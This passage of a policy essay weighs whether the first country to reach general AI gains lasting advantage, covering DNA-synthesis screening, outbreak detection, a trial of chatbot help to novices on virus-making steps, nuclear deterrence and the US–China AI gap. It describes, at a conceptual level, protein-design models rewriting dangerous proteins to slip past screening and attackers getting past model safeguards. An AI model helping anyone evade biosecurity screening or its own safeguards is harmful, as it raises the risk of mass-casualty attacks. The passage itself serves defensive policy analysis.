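| Designing vaccines and drugs | Predict and design proteins | Plan the research and choose the tools | Drugs already in stock |
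| Testing and manufacturing | Model doses and side effects | Draft trial plans and applications | Volunteers and factories |
| Limiting transmission | Very little | Help with supplies and advice | Masks and clean indoor air |

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists buy custom-made DNA online, and suppliers can use software to check each order for known dangerous sequences. In January 2026, Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that no federal rule required these checks. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

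On November 5, 2026, the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers who take the money will have to buy from certified suppliers, and that NIST, the government's standards institute, will test the screening software by trying to fool it. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories.

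In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for legislation to require screening of nucleic acid synthesis, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). These executives expect powerful AI soon, but the screening they are asking for doesn't require anything like it.

AI does make filtering harder. Protein-design models can rewrite a dangerous protein so that it looks unfamiliar to the software but might still work. The researchers who found this weakness also produced an update that flagged 97 percent of the rewritten versions, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave four updated tools a harder test, using fragments of 5,505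 sequences. Two tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved.

Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated screening tools are effective against the design models now in wide use. But they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as those models improve, and want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. Several of them work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so an independent test would be useful. A general model might help a reviewer check a suspicious customer's publications and past orders, but sequence design and screening both rely mostly on specialized biological software.

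Screening is not enough on its own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls it one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, according to a Chinese summary of a report in *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part in time.

### Noticing an outbreak

Infected people shed genetic material from many viruses into sewage, sometimes before they see a doctor. Laboratories can test sewage for a known virus without AI. To look for an unknown virus, they read all the genetic sequences in a sample, then use software to filter out the familiar sequences and identify others that are becoming more common.

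Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, officials who act nine days sooner face one-eighth as many. An engineered virus might not match any catalogued sequence, so a model that recognized danger in unfamiliar sequences would be useful. The company Radical Numerics says it has a specialized model that identifies both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Evaluating that claim requires the model's error rate. A system that checked 1,000 harmless samples a day and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would raise ten false alarms daily, and officials would soon ignore its warnings.

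A general model could help a small health department by checking each alarm against hospital admissions and travel records. Someone would still have to decide whether to warn the public on uncertain evidence.

### Designing vaccines and drugs

Narrow models have made their most obvious progress in design. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that researchers have developed proteins that attach to the influenza virus or the virus that causes COVID-19, which could lead to new treatments. Similar proteins can capture a virus from a sample so that a test can detect it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two models trained on genomes to design viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't.

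A general model can speed up this work by choosing and combining the narrow ones. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford described a "Virtual Lab" in which copies of GPT-4o acted as a lead scientist and several specialists. The copies combined existing protein models into a design process and, within days, produced 92 nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins meant to attach to the COVID-19 virus. In laboratory tests, two attached better to recent variants. No human team did the same job for comparison, and attaching to a virus is only an early step toward a drug. Still, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was nowhere near general AI, so researchers can get some of the benefit of generality from modest models.

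Britain is paying for both general and specialized AI. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab access to its general Gemini models and to specialized scientific models.

### From a design to a billion doses

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized it in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers, and manufacturers then needed many more months to supply the world. A general AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the 11 months between the genome's publication and authorization by about two days.

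The designers of the COVID-19 vaccines had a head start because they had studied related coronaviruses for years. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of work, and the difficulty of designing one is a large part of the reason. An unfamiliar engineered virus could be more like HIV than COVID-19 in this respect. That possibility is the best biological argument for more capable AI, which might find an approach nobody has thought of.

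Testing would still take time. Amodei says a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he warns in his June essay that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer models in place of some animal tests and some trial participants. He also expects better drugs to need smaller trials, because a large effect shows up in fewer patients. These proposals are sensible, and regulators could begin on them with today's narrow models. But no model can make a volunteer's immune system respond faster, and a rare side effect may appear only after many people have had the vaccine.

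### Masks and clean air

Some defenses work before anyone has identified the virus. Amodei lists better protective equipment, air purification and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect occupied rooms. He suggests investing in them but gives no results.

A simple calculation shows why clean indoor air and masks could matter so much. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. Starting from 100 cases, the fifth round of infection produces about 9,800 new cases. If clean indoor air halves transmission, the fifth round produces about 305. If masks then cut the remaining transmission by 30 percent, each case infects fewer than one other person, so the fifth round produces about 51 and the outbreak dies out. These percentages are illustrative, and the real reductions would be smaller wherever people catch the disease at home or refuse to wear masks.

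An air filter works equally well against an airborne virus whether nature, a terrorist or a general AI produced it. A country can install filters without being ahead of anyone in AI, but it needs to buy them before a pandemic because factories can't supply everyone in the first week. General AI might invent cheaper filters, but existing ones already remove most airborne particles.

### What novices did with a chatbot

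The knowledge used to make biological weapons is also used to make antidotes and vaccines, as Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times. Amodei worries most about people who want to kill on a large scale but lack the skill. Until now, he argues, people with the skill have rarely had the motive, but a "genius in everyone's pocket" would give the skill to those who do. He wrote that Anthropic's measurements suggested by mid-2025 that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

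The largest public test of this worry is a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). All had internet access, and half could also use the best models of mid-2025 with the biological safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that modeled steps in making a virus, using a harmless one.

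The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But this does not show that AI was useless to them. So few people finished that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore compatible with Amodei's doubling, but hard to reconcile with a tripling for this kind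 of work.

It is also weak evidence about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that many people in the AI group had failed at one task because of bad advice from the models as well as their own clumsiness in the laboratory. Of the 60 who requested materials for the task, only 29 ended up with a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind the bad advice. That suggests a new trial would find a larger effect, but nobody has yet published a comparable one with 2026 models.

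Results from tests done on a computer are more alarming. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Answering questions is easier than keeping cells alive, so that figure probably overstates how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody knows whether laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and recommends running such a trial every six months.

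Even a large effect on novices wouldn't increase attacks proportionally. Forecasters surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their estimate is a guess, but doubling the risk would be terrible if the outbreak killed millions.

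Keeping to narrow AI would not remove the danger either. Endy thinks chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk so far, but that models built specifically for biology could change this, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. Anyone who wants to ban general AI for safety would still need rules for small models that design genomes.

### What an attacker's advantage means for being first

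Amodei thinks defenders will struggle because a virus spreads by itself, while governments have to detect it and organize vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they do this extremely quickly, much of the harm will already have happened. He hopes technology may eventually favor defenders, but until then he regards prevention as the main defense. He is more hopeful about software, where he thinks defense could keep up with attack.

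If he is right, biology is an awkward argument for building general AI first. The first country to build it would also be the first to have a system that could teach a novice virology, and its safeguards would have to work from the first day. Anthropic uses software that detects and blocks dangerous biological answers, which accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Amodei fears that competitors will leave such software out to save money, and a faster race would probably make that more tempting.

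A lead could still be useful if the leader kept the model private and gave vetted scientists time to prepare. But some defenses take much longer than others to put in place. The new DNA policy takes 11 months to come fully into force, which fits within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to be ahead, while a new drug that takes seven years would arrive after that lead had ended. A government that wanted to use its lead well would therefore focus on screening, stockpiles and air filters, all of which it could start buying now.

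As in cyber defense, the defender would have to stay ahead of every potential attacker, because a terrorist needs access to only one capable model. If ten companies had such models, and each had an independent 2 percent chance per year of letting an attacker get past its safeguards, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be about 18 percent. An open-weight model would have no lasting safeguards.

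Supporters of racing can answer that somebody will build the model anyway, and that Chinese laboratories publish fewer safety tests. That is a fair reason to prefer a careful leader, and it would also justify giving trusted vaccine researchers the best available models, because an attacker's AI might produce something that existing drugs can't treat. But a careful American company can't protect Americans from a virus made with a careless company's model, since the virus will cross the border. Amodei, who is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

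## Whether arriving first gives lasting power

Supporters of racing often claim that the first country to have general AI could gain power that no rival would ever match, in addition to better missile defenses or vaccines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other advantages great enough for their holder "to achieve complete world domination".

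Lasting domination is a very high standard, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not meet it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the monopoly lasted just four years. Even in that time, it did not let the United States dominate. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

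Bostrom was also writing about superintelligence, so people who apply his term to general AI have to explain how machines roughly as capable as humans could give a country so much power. Some expect a single overwhelming weapon, while others expect a small lead to grow because AI speeds up AI research.

### A wonder weapon

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND vice president Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine a laboratory whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent. He warned that general AI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His example was an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computers that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not retaliate with a cyberattack of its own.

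However, the enemy might still have its nuclear missiles. The weapon could also stop working at any time, because it relies on a flaw that the target could repair. That makes it a poor threat, since a demonstration would show the target what to fix, but without one the target might not believe the threat.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists other proposals, such as AI that locates an enemy's nuclear weapons or outthinks human commanders. It accepts that such AI would be a significant advantage, but argues that powerful countries would still struggle to turn military strength into the political results they want. America's trouble with the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war is a recent example.

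Mitre also describes a slower change, in which general AI alters whether forces can hide, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and how far commanders should centralize decisions. He says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. If so, a country that came second but reorganized its army faster could end up stronger. He still wants the government to look for routes to a wonder weapon and to plan for China getting ahead, which is sensible because nobody can rule such a weapon out.

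### A lead that widens

A small lead could also grow if better AI makes AI research faster. Suppose a laboratory improves its AI by 10 percent, and the improved AI helps it find another 5 percent, then another 2.5 percent, and so on. These shrinking gains add up to 20 percent. But if each gain led to a slightly larger one, progress would accelerate until something such as a shortage of chips slowed it.

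Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Amodei's report of a marked acceleration that summer is consistent with their estimate, because feedback can fade out and still double the original gain, as in the example above. The feedback would become stronger if AI took over more of the research. Even then, it would widen the gap between two countries only if the follower could neither use similar AI in its own research nor copy the leader's results.

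Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when a temporary lead in general AI becomes permanent. He compares a leader and a follower by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. In simplified form, the gap in quality changes each year by

λ × (gap in quality) + β × (gap in use)

plus any head start the leader has at first. The most important number is λ. If λ is −0.15, copying and imitation halve the gap about every 4.6 years, leaving other effects aside. If it is 0.1, the gap doubles about every seven years. (Sytsma measures gaps as logarithms, so doubling one turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead.)

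A lead can also widen when λ is negative. Wide use of AI may teach its makers how to improve it, at a rate β, and better AI may encourage wider use, at a rate ρ. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when β × ρ exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise fade. If both gaps would fade at 0.2 a year, that product is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both 0.3 (β × ρ = 0.09) and disappears if both are 0.1 (β × ρ = 0.01). If hardware is scarce, a leader can instead spend its extra income on more hardware, which allows wider use and so more learning.

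Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and a wide range of other assumptions. The two sides converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was still growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a 24-month one. Runs that reached the gap took about ten years on average to do so, and in 96 percent of them AI progress was self-reinforcing (λ was positive).

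These percentages depend heavily on the range of λ values in the model. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs had self-reinforcing progress from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. If Cunningham and colleagues are right about the present, the 5 percent figure is probably the better guide for now. The upper limit of 0.50 rests partly on guesses, such as the assumption that a quarter of the leader's gain in research speed never spreads to the follower.

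Sytsma presents the results as possible patterns, not forecasts. He assumes that general AI can replace all human labor, works reliably and stays under control. He takes no position on whether a huge economic lead would bring military or political dominance.

He tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In the strongest version of one policy, the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its research and its use of AI. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier helped, which gives governments a reason to find out soon how strongly progress reinforces itself.

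### Turning general AI into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, assumes that general AI exists or is about to. Stokes argues that having it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that might not always work. The report relies on what Stokes calls informed speculation, but it at least breaks Bauschard's question about how a lead in AI models becomes domination into parts, and it names five ways general AI could change the balance of power.

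The most direct way that reaching general AI first could give a country lasting power is through faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, though the country would still need factories and electricity. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, says that China installs 54 percent of the world's industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. These figures suggest that China could come second and still benefit more in manufacturing, though they don't show that it would use general AI well.

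If people everywhere get their news and advice from one country's AI, its government may also be able to shape what they believe. For this kind of influence, the most widely used model could matter more than the most capable one. The Cipher Brief reports more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and argues that China usually competes on price and speed, offering products that are good enough.

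New military capabilities are the third, and being ahead would probably help most with weapons research.

The fourth, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, could weaken the country that reaches general AI first. That country would have the least experience to learn from. If the damage stayed within its borders, its rival might be able to learn from its mistakes.

The last effects are political and follow from the others. Mass unemployment could divide the leading country, and its allies might resent depending on it. CNAS therefore recommends programs to soften the social effects and advises Washington not to constrain other countries' choices unnecessarily.

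It also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal general AI if China gets it first. That advice would make little sense if the first country were certain to keep its lead. China could do the same if the United States got there first.

Governments might not know who was first, and a leader unsure of its position could hardly plan around it. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an account of the CNAS report, explains that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear program, because chips, datacenters, power and skilled staff all have civilian uses and don't prove that a secret project exists.

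### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A country that can still destroy its rival's cities has some protection against that rival, however far behind it is in AI. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could remove this protection by the mid-2030s. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

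To do that, it would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy missile silos before they fired, and shoot down any missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks cost has prevented this more than physical limits have. He expects AI to make designing and building military equipment about ten times cheaper, mostly by replacing engineers and office staff.

Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total, so rockets would be two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale reasonably expects some savings in production, because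 it includes engineering work and overpriced parts. But a company building tens of thousands of identical interceptors would probably spend a smaller share on research.

His missile-defense example requires an even bigger saving. In it, AI cuts the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. If the interceptor became only ten times cheaper, it would cost as much as the missile, and the attacker would break even.

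Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Pimpale says radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and laser satellites can detect a submarine up to 200 meters down in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. But Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) says the laws of physics "for now" leave the seas "far from transparent". Goldstein and Salib, who examine whether general AI would break deterrence, also note that seawater limits detection.

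The disagreement is mainly about the future. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress. Before its first deployment, the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would face sensors 50 years more advanced than those its planners expected at the end of its service. The scenario is hypothetical, and AI cannot speed up a season of tests at sea. A rival with good AI of its own could also design quieter submarines.

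An attacker would need to find all of the submarines at once. For illustration, if it had a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of five, and the chances were independent, at least one would survive 23 percent of the time. To reduce that risk to 1 percent, the attacker would need a 99.8 percent chance against each. Pimpale says a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. A large improvement in detection might therefore still leave deterrence intact.

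Mobile missiles may be in more danger than submarines. China and Russia can move some launchers by road, but radar satellites could watch them day and night because they are not hidden by seawater. A launcher is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is. The defender can use tunnels, decoys and wider dispersal, none of which requires general AI, but it would have to keep them effective against a steadily improving system.

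Silos don't move, so an attacker only has to hit them before their missiles launch. Pimpale suggests that submarine-launched missiles flying on low paths could travel 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, leaving the defender little time to decide. He also thinks that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so an AI could not simply hack them. The systems that carry launch orders might be more vulnerable. Pimpale thinks AI probably could not take over a country's early-warning system, but might confuse it or delay a response. However, an attacker could not rehearse on a full copy of Russia's command network, as Anthropic can with Firefox, because nobody has one.

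A government that feared losing its command system could also automate retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", discussed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, is a precedent. Automation would make a disarming attack less attractive but an accidental war more likely. According to the same discussion, AI systems in simulated war games are quicker to use force than people.

Within Pimpale's timetable, a general AI able to disarm a major nuclear power looks possible but unlikely, because so many difficult things would have to work at once. His warning about what governments might do beforehand is more convincing. If they believe, even wrongly, that a rival could disarm them, they may build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first sign of attack.

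The leader's preparations for an attack would also be hard to hide. A rival would see thousands of satellites and interceptors going into orbit and could build more missiles, improve its own AI or try to sabotage the leader's. Pimpale concedes that the leader would have little reason to sign a treaty that only protected the rival. But the leader would have to stay far enough ahead for the years it took to build these systems.

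### How long a leader could act alone

Whoever reaches general AI first still needs time to field the new capabilities it produces. The leader's opportunity therefore lasts roughly as long as its lead in AI minus that fielding time. During this period, the leader is using a new capability and the rival doesn't yet have comparable AI to counter it.

| Lead over the rival | Fielded in 1 month | Fielded in 3 months | Fielded in 18 months | Fielded in 5 years |
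|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 3 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 11 months | 9 months | None | None |
| 24 months | 23 months | 21 months | 6 months | None |
| 36 months | 35 months | 33 months | 18 months | None |

A country with a six-month lead that needs 18 months to field a weapon gets no period of exclusive use. One with a 24-month lead that needs three months to field it gets 21 months of exclusive use. Even if the first country cut its fielding time by a year, it would still have no exclusive use unless it also lengthened its lead. A delay of a few months would matter little to the second country.

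The measure is cautious because it assumes the rival can respond as soon as it has the AI. If the rival also needs 18 months to build the same weapon, a leader with a six-month lead will have that weapon alone for six months. But the rival may not need to copy the weapon. Within days, it might find a cheap defense or use its own AI to repair the flaws that a cyberweapon exploits.

Amodei's comparison to Marines facing medieval swordsmen assumes a three-year lead and finished weapons, since the Marines already have their rifles. A country whose AI was three years better but whose weapons had not changed would be more like a medieval kingdom with brilliant engineers. It might win easily if it had time to build what they designed.

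If states can deploy new AI capabilities in "weeks, not years", as Anthropic claims, such a country would have nearly the whole three years. The claim is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for a network of satellites, since even a replacement Tomahawk missile takes about four years. It may also be optimistic for some military software, because the Pentagon has had difficulty connecting new models to classified systems.

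A lead of a year or two could be valuable in cyberwarfare and intelligence but help little with a nuclear attack. An exception would be if AI made research and construction fast enough to do five years of work in one. How much the AI sped up further progress would then matter more than the length of the initial lead.

The Pentagon could measure how long each new model takes to go from release to everyday use in ordinary units, with separate figures for cyber operations, planning and weapons. If cyber units took one month and the others took 18 months, a 12-month lead would help mainly in cyber operations.

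Laboratories could measure how much AI speeds up AI research by giving similar teams models of different ages and the same computing budget, then comparing how much each team improved a new model. They would have to repeat the test with every generation. If each generation sped up research by more than the last, even as the remaining problems got harder, that would be good evidence for Amodei's claim that an early lead could grow. If the benefit leveled off, or followers kept catching up after the leader had automated much of its research, CNAS's doubts that arriving first automatically brings dominance would look much stronger.

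A navy could test whether newer AI makes nuclear-armed submarines easier to find by having teams search for its own submarines with the same sensors, some using older AI and others newer AI. It would need to report the teams' worst results as well as their average, because a deterrent can survive if even one submarine escapes. The price of interceptors is easier to track. If it fell tenfold while the price of missiles stayed the same, Pimpale's forecast would deserve much more weight.

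## Whether China is racing and whether a lead can be kept

A country that needs a lead of a year or two to gain much from general AI has to know whether its rival is trying to be first, and whether it can hold the rival back that long. These questions are separate because a rival that isn't racing can still follow closely.

### What Beijing wants

China's official plans mostly concern the use of AI. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models well short of general AI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress partly because Beijing wants them to and partly because of the constraints they work under. One of those constraints is money. According to Chan, Alibaba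 plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese developers' focus on efficiency is therefore weak evidence of what China wants, because companies with so much less to spend would have to be efficient whatever they were trying to build.

The official language is also ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The latest Five-Year Plan mentions "embodied AI", meaning AI built into robots and self-driving cars. The policy journal *American Affairs* contrasts this with the American faith in ever larger language models. But in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI sees signs in the same plan that China is starting to push harder for AGI.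 Both readings could be right, because supporters of embodied AI may see it as a better route to general AI.

Beijing's chip policy is more informative. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit concerned about AI risk, Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect China's own chip industry. A government that cared above all about reaching general AI first would probably have bought every chip it could get and concentrated its scarce supply in one or two laboratories. Instead, China has dozens of capable companies that take turns leading, as Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

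Some of those companies do want general AI. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have each said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, according to American Affairs, and DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it too. China's army also wants good AI, and Anthropic says army strategists see "intelligentization" as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. But an army can do a lot of that with the best commercial models, without a general AI program of its own.

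Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow" in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), which is based partly on private conversations. Under this strategy, China spends about ten years catching up in chipmaking. Meanwhile, it accepts models one or two years behind America's but puts them into factories, drones and missile targeting faster than America does.

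If he is right, the date when China reaches general AI depends heavily on when America does. If China were six months behind, it would arrive in mid-2029 if America arrived at the start of 2029, and in mid-2031 if America arrived at the start of 2031. That weakens the claim that America must hurry because China will get there on a fixed date. America still couldn't pause for long, because companies like Moonshot would eventually overtake it.

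### How a mistaken belief can start a race

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built more than 1,000 of its own.

The same could happen with AI. If American officials mistook Moonshot's mission for state policy and doubled their spending, Chinese planners would see the increase without knowing it was based on a mistake. They might respond by moving chips from robotics into a national program for general AI. Washington would then have the evidence of a Chinese race to general AI that it lacked when it raised its spending.

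The United States could also wrongly conclude that China is not racing, because a government racing in secret might still publish plans about robots. American intelligence agencies should therefore watch for changes in Beijing's behavior, such as buying the H200s after all or concentrating chips in one laboratory.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into an index, then estimates how long ago the best American model matched today's best Chinese model. Others, including Stanford University's AI Index and Bloomberg Intelligence, compare test scores directly. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) summarizes the Stanford index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives Bloomberg's estimate. Inc. Russia reports that estimate alongside a less flattering one from NIST. The most recent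 scores are in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which uses the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
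| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Best Chinese and American scores on one test | 3 percent |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Best Chinese and American scores | 47 against 65 |

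Chinese experts disagree as well. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap at two to three months, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ*, while Tang Jie of Zhipu has said it may be widening.

Much of the disagreement over the size of the gap comes from the tests. Bloomberg's 3 percent is the gap between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 81.1, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, with 83.4, on a test called LiveBench, as Washington Hispanic's *China reduce a solo 3% la brecha con EE.UU. en IA* explains. Later in October, Artificial Analysis changed its index to give private questions or hidden answers 60 percent of the weight. On the new version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better than DeepSeek's model, with 46. Developers can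 train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, and private questions prevent much of that. The new index also has more long practical tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Results also vary by subject. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose. Most measures leave out price, which matters a lot for adoption. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg Businessweek had several models build the same shopping website, the job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5.

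Epoch's four-month figure is generous to open-weight models, because Epoch counts one as having caught up if its score is not clearly worse, allowing for statistical error. Using Epoch's best estimate of each score, the gap would be six months, according to its method note, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. The gap also only roughly compares China with America. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese companies have begun keeping some of their best models closed.

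American companies also have models that outsiders can't test. One forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the gap between publicly available models at under two months in April 2026. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and the commenter thinks that alone makes the true gap about six months. The longer figure is more relevant to national security, since a government may be able to use an unreleased model.

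Finally, the lag is shortest just after a big Chinese release and grows until the next one. *How far behind are open models?* points out that researchers can only look back and measure the age of the American model that China has just matched. China could take longer than that to match today's best American model if new restrictions slow it down. Ahmed's warning that the lag may grow to nine months is therefore compatible with a measured lag of six or seven.

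A lag of six to nine months for Chinese models seems the best guess for late 2026, because American models mostly do better on the tests that are hardest to train for. That is well short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's optimistic scenario.

### Counting the chips

America's advantage in computing power is much larger than its advantage in models. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

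The ratio of American to Chinese computing power is smaller for the chips each country has than for the chips it makes, because China gets many of its chips from America. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips. Some companies buy them legally and others smuggle them. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

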